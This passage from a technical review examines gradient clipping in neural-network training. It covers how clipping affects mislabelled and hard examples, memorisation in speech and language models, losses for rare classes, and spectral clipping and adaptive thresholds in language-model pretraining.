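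A further experiment separated wrong labels from hard examples. It used 1,536 SNLI training examples, about 10% of them with deliberately wrong labels. The rest were divided by how often their gradients had been clipped in the run with clipping. About 15% of the data were unaltered examples clipped more than 375 times. With batches of 64, each example comes up about 417 times in 10,000 steps, so these were clipped at least 90% of the time (own calculation). The table gives the test accuracy of new models trained on different parts of the data.

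| Training data | Unclipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples only | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Easy and hard examples | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Easy and mislabelled examples | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three | 77.6% | 79.4% |

Clipping made no difference once the hard and mislabelled examples were removed, which supports the view that it helps by giving them less weight. Removing the hard examples also raised accuracy without clipping by 1.1 points, though this is close to the variation between runs. Training on the hard examples had kept the model from being overconfident. Without them, the share of predictions with a confidence above 0.93 rose from about 23% to 53%, and the calibration error rose from 0.032 to 0.057.

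It is not clear that clipping should have reduced the weight of these hard examples. Gollapudi and colleagues print several of the most frequently clipped ones and sort them into mislabelled and ambiguous. One of the "mislabelled" pairs describes people in a restaurant, followed by "The diners are at a restaurant". Its label says that the second sentence follows from the first, which is correct, and the model's answer was wrong. Another pair describes two women embracing little girls, followed by the statement that the women left their children behind. The label is contradiction, which also seems right. In cases like these, the large gradient came from a mistake by the model, which training is supposed to correct.

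### Trimming the extremes for each parameter

A related idea limits outliers separately for each parameter, regardless of the length of an example's whole gradient. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that neural networks generalise because similar examples have similar gradients. Suppose that example a can be fitted equally well in two ways, one of which also helps fit example b. The gradients of a and b add up only in the direction that helps both, so training moves fastest in that direction. Patterns that many examples share are therefore learned first, while memorising a single example requires moving in a weak direction to which only that example contributes.

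If weak gradient directions cause overfitting, suppressing them should reduce it. Chatterjee tested this on MNIST with between 0% and 100% of the labels randomly shuffled. The method, called winsorising, sorts the 100 per-example gradients in the batch for each parameter and replaces the k largest and k smallest with the nearest remaining value. With k of 2 or more, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were still correct, so the networks were not memorising the wrong ones. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew more slowly as k increased. With strong winsorising, however, training and test accuracy both peaked and then fell. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the same benefit in later experiments and treats it as direct evidence that weak directions cause overfitting.

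Winsorising targets memorisation more directly than norm clipping does. If only one or two examples in the batch have a nonzero gradient for some parameter, trimming with k = 2 sets those gradients to zero, however small they were, whereas norm clipping would leave small ones unchanged. But the same rule removes anything rare. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 100 contains three or more of its examples only about 8% of the time (own calculation). In the other batches, a parameter that only this class uses doesn't move.

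### Memorisation under clipping alone

Memorising wrong labels harms accuracy, but memorising correct training data can also be a problem, for example if a model reveals private text. Differentially private training limits memorisation by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) tested how well clipping alone limits memorisation in speech recognition models, in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*.

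They generated recordings of seven random common words, sped up fourfold so that a model could transcribe them only by memorising them. They planted each recording between one and 16 times in the fine-tuning data. To measure memorisation, they ranked each planted recording among 20,000 similar ones that the model had not been trained on, by how accurately the model transcribed it. The exposure is log₂(20,000/rank). It is 14.3 for a recording that ranks first and 1 for one in the middle, which is the typical rank if the model has memorised nothing.

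Without clipping, recordings that appeared 16 times almost always reached the maximum exposure in a model with 600 million parameters. With per-example clipping, exposure stayed around 1 regardless of how many times a recording appeared. The table shows how much clipping slowed training and how much it raised the word error rate, which is the share of words the model gets wrong on ordinary speech.

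| Model and method | Word error rate | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, no clipping | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| 300 million, clipping each example | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| 300 million, clipping groups of four | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600 million parameters, no clipping | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| 600 million, clipping each example | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| 600 million, clipping groups of four | 3.87% | 1.96 |

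Clipping the average gradient of the four examples on each processor avoided most of the overhead of per-example clipping and protected against memorisation almost as well, though the protection was weaker for recordings that appeared many times. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) notes that the protection also weakens as more examples are averaged together.

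These results come from planted recordings, and clipping without noise gives no formal guarantee for other data. It is also unclear how far they carry over to text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) examines how the Pythia language models memorise both rare and often-repeated passages. In both cases, memorisation depended on aligned gradients for the passage. Training on other data made the models forget the repeated passages, which explains why those passages need so many copies to be memorised. Per-example clipping would limit how much each copy could change the model, so it should raise the number of copies needed, but the study did not test clipping.

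Memorisation can be useful. Hedderich cites a theory that language models need it to fit the rare cases in their training data. A fact that appears in a single document has no similar examples to support it, so a model can learn it only by memorising it.

### Losses for under-represented groups

Most research on whether clipping harms small groups has looked at private training, where thresholds are low. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how much of each class's gradient remains after clipping. The retained weight of a class is the average of min(1, c/‖g‖) over its examples, where c is the threshold and g is an example's gradient. With a threshold of 1, a class whose gradients have norm 0.5 has a retained weight of 1, and a class whose gradients have norm 5 has a retained weight of 0.2. With a threshold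 of 5, both classes have a retained weight of 1.

They fine-tuned image classifiers on SUN397, a collection of about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, some much more common than others. Low thresholds reduced the weight of classes most where the model was least accurate, and the difference grew as the task became harder. Raising the threshold restored much of the accuracy on the hard classes and slightly reduced it on the easy ones.

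The standard advice is to lower the threshold when stronger privacy requires more noise, but Rehn and colleagues often found that a higher threshold worked better. More noise made learning harder and the gradients longer, so a low threshold discarded too much of the signal from the hard examples. Their accuracy figures include the effect of the noise and so don't isolate the effect of clipping, but the retained weights measure clipping directly. They also cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) and Esipova and colleagues (2023) on how clipping bias tends to widen accuracy gaps between groups.

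*Revisit Micro-batch Clipping* (Wang, 2024) provides evidence from training without noise. The method divides each batch into small groups and shrinks every group's average gradient to the norm of the shortest one. Wang argues that this can help because some examples, called draggers, have large gradients at right angles to the rest and slow training. The method raised the accuracy of an image classifier trained on ImageNet from 81.8% to 83.3%.

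The results were mixed when Wang fine-tuned T5, a language model, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks of very different sizes. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.3% on the largest task, which has 101,000 training examples, but fell on smaller ones. The average over all tasks, weighted by size, rose by only 0.1 points. Wang thinks the gradients of the small tasks looked like draggers, and warns against using the method on unbalanced data from several sources.

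### When a large gradient marks an error

A long gradient shows only that the model currently fits an example badly. The label may be wrong, the example may be of a rare kind, or the model may not have learned a common pattern yet. Clipping shortens a gradient of a given length by the same amount in each case.

As the three-point example showed, the effect of clipping on new data depends on whether similar cases will occur again with the same answer. New data will contain more photographs of unusual scenes and more recordings of uncommon accents, and clipping reduces the weight of the only examples that could teach the model to handle them. In the speech experiments, 16 copies of a planted recording were not enough for a clipped model to learn it. The words were random, so failing to learn them did no harm, but a clipped model might also fail to learn an uncommon accent from 16 recordings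 of one speaker.

This problem is worse for losses that level off. Under the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10, if the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.001, that example has almost no influence, whether the label or the model is wrong. A model that starts out badly wrong about a rare class may therefore never learn to classify it correctly. Menon and colleagues recommend a higher τ when most labels are correct.

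Timing helps somewhat in distinguishing mislabelled examples from hard ones. In Chatterjee's experiments with shuffled labels, networks learned the correctly labelled examples faster than the mislabelled ones, so an example whose gradient is still large after the model has fitted most of the data is more likely to be an error than one whose gradient is large only at the start. But a rare valid example would also be slow to learn. Counting how often training clips each example, as Gollapudi and colleagues did, produces a short list that a person could check, and the restaurant sentence shows why the list needs checking.

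Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether clipping has suppressed errors or rare cases. Clipping raised accuracy on SNLI by about two points. If a group made up 2% of the test set and its accuracy fell from 80% to zero, the average would fall by only 1.6 points (own calculation), so an improvement elsewhere could easily hide the loss. Gollapudi and colleagues report accuracy for whole test sets, which can't rule this out.

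## Clipping in large-scale training

Training a large language model uses most of the text about once, which leaves little room for a generalisation gap. Engineers therefore judge clipping by its effect on training stability, training speed and the final loss on held-out text (the validation loss). A lower validation loss in this setting mostly means that training fitted the data distribution better, as in the linear regression with fresh examples.

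### Thresholds in language-model experiments

Researchers who pretrain language models usually leave gradient clipping on, even when they are testing something else. Jiang and colleagues followed a published benchmark protocol and clipped the global norm at 0.5 for a model with 160 million parameters and at 0.1 for models with about 800 million. They used the same thresholds for every optimiser they compared. Pethick and colleagues clipped gradients for AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, but not for Scion, whose steps have a fixed size anyway.

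The best threshold depends heavily on the optimiser. Yukhimchuk and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text and ran a 50-trial automated search for each method. The best norm threshold was 2.18 for SGD with momentum, 2.06 for Muon and 0.046 for Adam. These thresholds are hard to compare because Adam divides out the scale of its gradients.

### When only the clipped run has a suitable learning rate

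Clipping often makes a higher learning rate usable, and comparisons at that rate can make clipping look better than it is. On the loss 15w² from the section on flat minima, unclipped training diverges at a learning rate of 0.1, while clipped training keeps bouncing near the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.05, however, unclipped training halves its distance from the minimum at every step and soon reaches a lower loss than the clipped run (own calculation). Comparing the two at a rate where only the clipped run is stable shows that clipping stabilises training at that rate, but not whether it beats the best unclipped run.

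Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, reports a large gain of this kind in domain adaptation, which means training a model on labelled data from one source so that it works on data from another. The model learned to recognise 31 kinds of object from webcam photographs and then had to recognise them in Amazon product pictures. In each of five rounds, the method also chose 2% of the Amazon pictures for people to label. The model was trained with the usual classification loss and adversarial losses, which can make training unstable.

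With a learning rate of 0.01, clipping the gradient to a norm of 1 raised accuracy by more than 10% in every round. Without clipping, the model did not improve steadily even as it received more labels. Rangwani plausibly attributes the gain to stability at a relatively high learning rate, but reports no separate tuning for the unclipped run. The clipped version also beat an earlier version of the method, which used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and averaged the weights to keep training stable. But the two versions differ in optimiser, learning rate and how they stabilise training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clipping.

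The ablation also does not show that clipping acted as a regulariser. It gives accuracy on the new kind of picture but not the matching training accuracy, and an unstable run can have low accuracy on both.

### Clipping in place of a falling learning rate

The experiments on Scion show how much the learning-rate schedule matters. Plain Scion takes steps of a fixed size, while the clipped version lets them shrink when the gradient is small. Pethick and colleagues prove what this changes when the gradients are exact and the loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth. Let F be the excess loss at the start and s the step size. After T steps of a fixed-size method, the smallest gradient norm so far is at most

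2F/(sT) + 2L₀s

The second term doesn't shrink however long training runs, because the steps keep overshooting. For the clipped method with suitable settings, the limit is

√(L₀F/T) + 2L₁F/T

which goes to zero. With F = L₀ = L₁ = 1 and s = 0.01, the limits after a million steps are 0.020 without clipping and 0.001 with it (own calculation).

A falling learning rate also removes the leftover term, since s goes to zero. Clipping should therefore help most when the learning rate is constant, and two sets of experiments fit this. The first trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, with five runs each for the clipped and unclipped versions and step sizes tuned separately. Clipping improved test accuracy substantially at a constant learning rate, but the two versions did about equally well when the learning rate fell linearly to zero.

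The second set of experiments trained NanoGPT, a small language model, for 5,100 steps on web text. At a constant learning rate, clipping sped up training by more than 10% with both 124 million and a billion parameters. When the learning rate fell over the last 28.5% of the run, the smaller model reached about the same final loss with or without clipping. Pethick and colleagues used one step size for both schedules, taken from earlier tuning of Scion, and it is unlikely to be the best for both. Part of the speedup at a constant rate may come from a step size that was too large for the unclipped run. Engineers nearly always lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the practical gain from clipping here seems small.

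A third experiment doesn't fit this explanation. On DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet, clipping gave an 11% speedup even though the learning rate fell throughout. The gradient norm rose during training, so the steps did not shrink towards the end in the way the theory describes. Pethick and colleagues leave this unexplained. Clipping may have worked as a warm-up. If the gradient norm began below the threshold, the clipped run took shorter steps early on and full steps later. Neither run had any other warm-up. Both used the same maximum learning rate, which came from tuning plain Scion, so it should not have favoured the clipped version.

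### Spikes and moving thresholds

Another reason to clip is that the loss of a large model sometimes jumps during training. A few unusual tokens can make one or two singular values of a gradient matrix very large while the rest barely change (see the section on clipping rules). Jiang and colleagues analysed SGD when the gradient noise contains such spikes. For global-norm clipping, their upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given gradient norm grows with the square of the spike's size, because clipping shrinks the whole gradient along with the spike. For spectral clipping, the bound stops growing once the spikes are large enough. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that global-norm clipping needs that many steps.

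A fixed threshold is awkward because gradients change in size. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, the largest singular values fell as training went on and differed between layers. A threshold that catches spikes early in training may therefore be too high to catch them later. Yukhimchuk and colleagues propose two thresholds that adjust themselves, with a separate value for each layer. One is a running average of the largest singular value,

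τₖ = 0.9 τₖ₋₁ + 0.1 σₖ

where σₖ is the largest singular value at step k (leaving out a correction for the first few steps). The other is the 85th percentile of the largest singular values from the last 100 steps.

A single spike can keep the running-average threshold too high for many steps, a weakness its inventors acknowledge. Suppose the largest singular value is usually 1 and jumps to 1,000 for one step. Training clips this spike to 1, because the threshold comes from earlier steps, but the next threshold rises to about 101 and takes 44 steps to fall below 2 again. A second spike of 100 right after the first would pass unclipped. The percentile threshold hardly moves until more than a dozen of the last 100 steps contain spikes, but it clips about 15% of steps even when nothing unusual is happening (own calculation).

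Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested both rules on a small network that learned to multiply three of its 100 inputs. At each step, they added heavy-tailed noise to the gradients with 10% probability. SGD with momentum did best with the percentile rule, and the running average did about as well as a carefully tuned fixed threshold. The test favoured their method because the added noise affected only one singular direction, a case that spectral clipping handles well.

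The paper also compares fixed thresholds on more realistic tasks. For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained for eight epochs on CIFAR-10, settings were tuned separately for SGD with no clipping, norm clipping and spectral clipping, and spectral clipping gave the best validation accuracy. For GPT-2, spectral clipping did better than norm clipping with SGD, Adam and Muon. With SGD, the training loss after 45 minutes was 2.6% lower with spectral clipping than with norm clipping. The GPT-2 comparison has no unclipped run, so it doesn't show whether clipping was necessary.

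Whether a lower training loss means a better model depends on the data. If GPT-2 was trained on each text only once, its training loss was close to a test loss. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found a larger gain, 8.2% after two hours, when they trained a small character-level model on the works of Shakespeare. That data set has only about a million characters, so the model must have been trained on the same text many times, and a lower training loss there could simply mean more memorisation.

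### Clipping the update and leaving the rest alone

The best-controlled language-model experiments come from Jiang and colleagues. They took several optimisers and applied spectral clipping to the finished update, leaving the optimiser itself as it was. They used a smooth version of clipping that replaces each singular value σ with

σ/√(1 + σ²/c²)

With c = 10, the setting for most models, a singular value of 1 stays at about 1, while 10 becomes 7.1 and 100 becomes 9.95. Every run used gradient clipping, whether or not it also capped the update.

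The table shows the validation loss of a model with 780 million parameters after 16,000 steps, or about 16.6 billion tokens. Signum uses the signs of a running average of the gradients. AdEMAMix adds an extra, slower average of the gradients to Adam, and MARS adds a correction to Adam that uses the previous gradient.

| Optimiser | Learning rate, unclipped update | Learning rate, clipped update | Loss, unclipped | Loss, clipped | Loss, unclipped, 20% more steps |
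|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.608 | 2.582 | 2.590 |
| Signum | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 2.600 | 2.573 | 2.580 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 2.591 | 2.574 | 2.571 |
| MARS | 0.003 | 0.003 | 2.598 | 2.573 | 2.579 |

Clipping the update lowered the loss for all four optimisers. For AdamW, the loss fell by 0.026, which means the model gave the correct next token about 2.6% more probability on geometric average (own calculation). For three of the four, clipping lowered the loss more than extending training by 20% did. Clipping added about 2% to the time per step at this size, but 17% to 19% for the 160-million-parameter model.

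A higher learning rate can't explain all of the gains from clipping. Jiang and colleagues tried two or three learning rates for each unclipped optimiser, and for AdamW and MARS the best rate was the one they used with clipping. Clipping still helped these two as much as it helped Signum, whose clipped version ran at five times the unclipped rate.

Even for Signum, the higher learning rate made little difference to the length of the steps. For a 1,280 × 1,280 weight matrix, an update made of signs has a norm of 1,280, so an unclipped step at a learning rate of 0.0002 has length 0.26. With c = 10, the clipped update has a norm of at most 358, so a step at a learning rate of 0.001 has length at most 0.36. The typical singular value of such a sign matrix is about 36, well above the cap of 10, so clipping acts at every step, not just during spikes. Its main effect is to spread the movement more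 evenly over the singular directions (own calculation).

However, making the update's singular values too even raises the validation loss. On the 160-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a validation loss of 2.958 without the cap and 2.936 with c = 10 or 20. Thresholds of 5 and 50 were almost as good, but c = 1 gave 2.975, worse than no cap. Setting all the singular values of AdamW's update to the same size, as Muon does with its own average of the gradients, gave 2.973 at best.

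The benefit also varied between experiments. In short runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, clipping the update of AdEMAMix improved the loss by only 0.007 at each of two learning rates. SOAP, an optimiser without spectral clipping that takes about 20% longer per step, reached a loss of 2.571 on the 780-million-parameter model, slightly better than any of the clipped optimisers.

Jiang and colleagues also measured accuracy on ten standard language tasks for a model with 820 million parameters. Clipping raised the average from 49.8% to 50.3% for AdamW, from 49.8% to 51.6% for Signum and from 49.1% to 51.0% for AdEMAMix. More than half of AdEMAMix's gain (own calculation) came from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which the unclipped model scored 43%, worse than guessing. The validation losses are therefore better evidence of clipping's effect than these accuracies.

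Jiang and colleagues think part of the benefit is regularisation. They prove that, for SGD with momentum, clipping the update and decaying the weights amounts to minimising the loss plus a penalty on large weights while limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix. The clipped models ended with smaller weights, but all the runs used a weight decay of 0.1, so it is unclear whether stronger decay alone would have given the same gain. There is also little overfitting to prevent when a model is trained on its text about once. Smaller weights could instead have helped by making training easier.

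### Clipping before or after the optimiser

Jiang and colleagues tested whether clipping the gradient helps once the update is clipped. They trained the 160-million-parameter model with Signum on batches of only eight sequences, which makes the gradients noisy. Clipping the update gave a validation loss of 3.439. Adding spectral clipping of the gradient lowered it to 3.431 with a fixed threshold and 3.425 with a falling one. With larger batches and cleaner text, adding gradient clipping lowered the loss by only 0.005.

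Clipping the update seems to have made a much larger difference, since the best loss for unclipped Signum was 3.688. But the learning rate matters here too. The clipped version ran at 0.001, while unclipped Signum scored 4.955 at 0.0002 and 3.688 at 0.0001, the lowest rate listed. Its loss was still falling steeply as the rate came down, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

This ablation doesn't show that engineers can switch off ordinary gradient clipping for Adam. Signum keeps no average of squared gradients, so a spike doesn't cause the long run of short steps seen in the example with Adam. The main AdamW runs don't show this either, because they all used gradient clipping.

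### The comparison that Fu and Zheng left open

Fu and Zheng asked how training with bounded updates compares with the same training without the bound. The AdamW runs come close to answering this, because they use the same optimiser, data and learning rate with and without a cap on the finished update. The cap applies to the spectral norm, whereas Fu and Zheng's L limits the ordinary norm, but capping the spectral norm also limits the ordinary norm. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, a spectral cap of 10 lowers the limit on the ordinary norm from Adam's built-in value of about 9,300 to 358.

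Fu and Zheng's bound on the generalisation gap grows as L^(2/3). For that matrix, the cap lowers the bound by a factor of about nine if the other terms stay the same (own calculation). The whole model's validation loss fell by 1%, but Jiang and colleagues did not report the generalisation gap.
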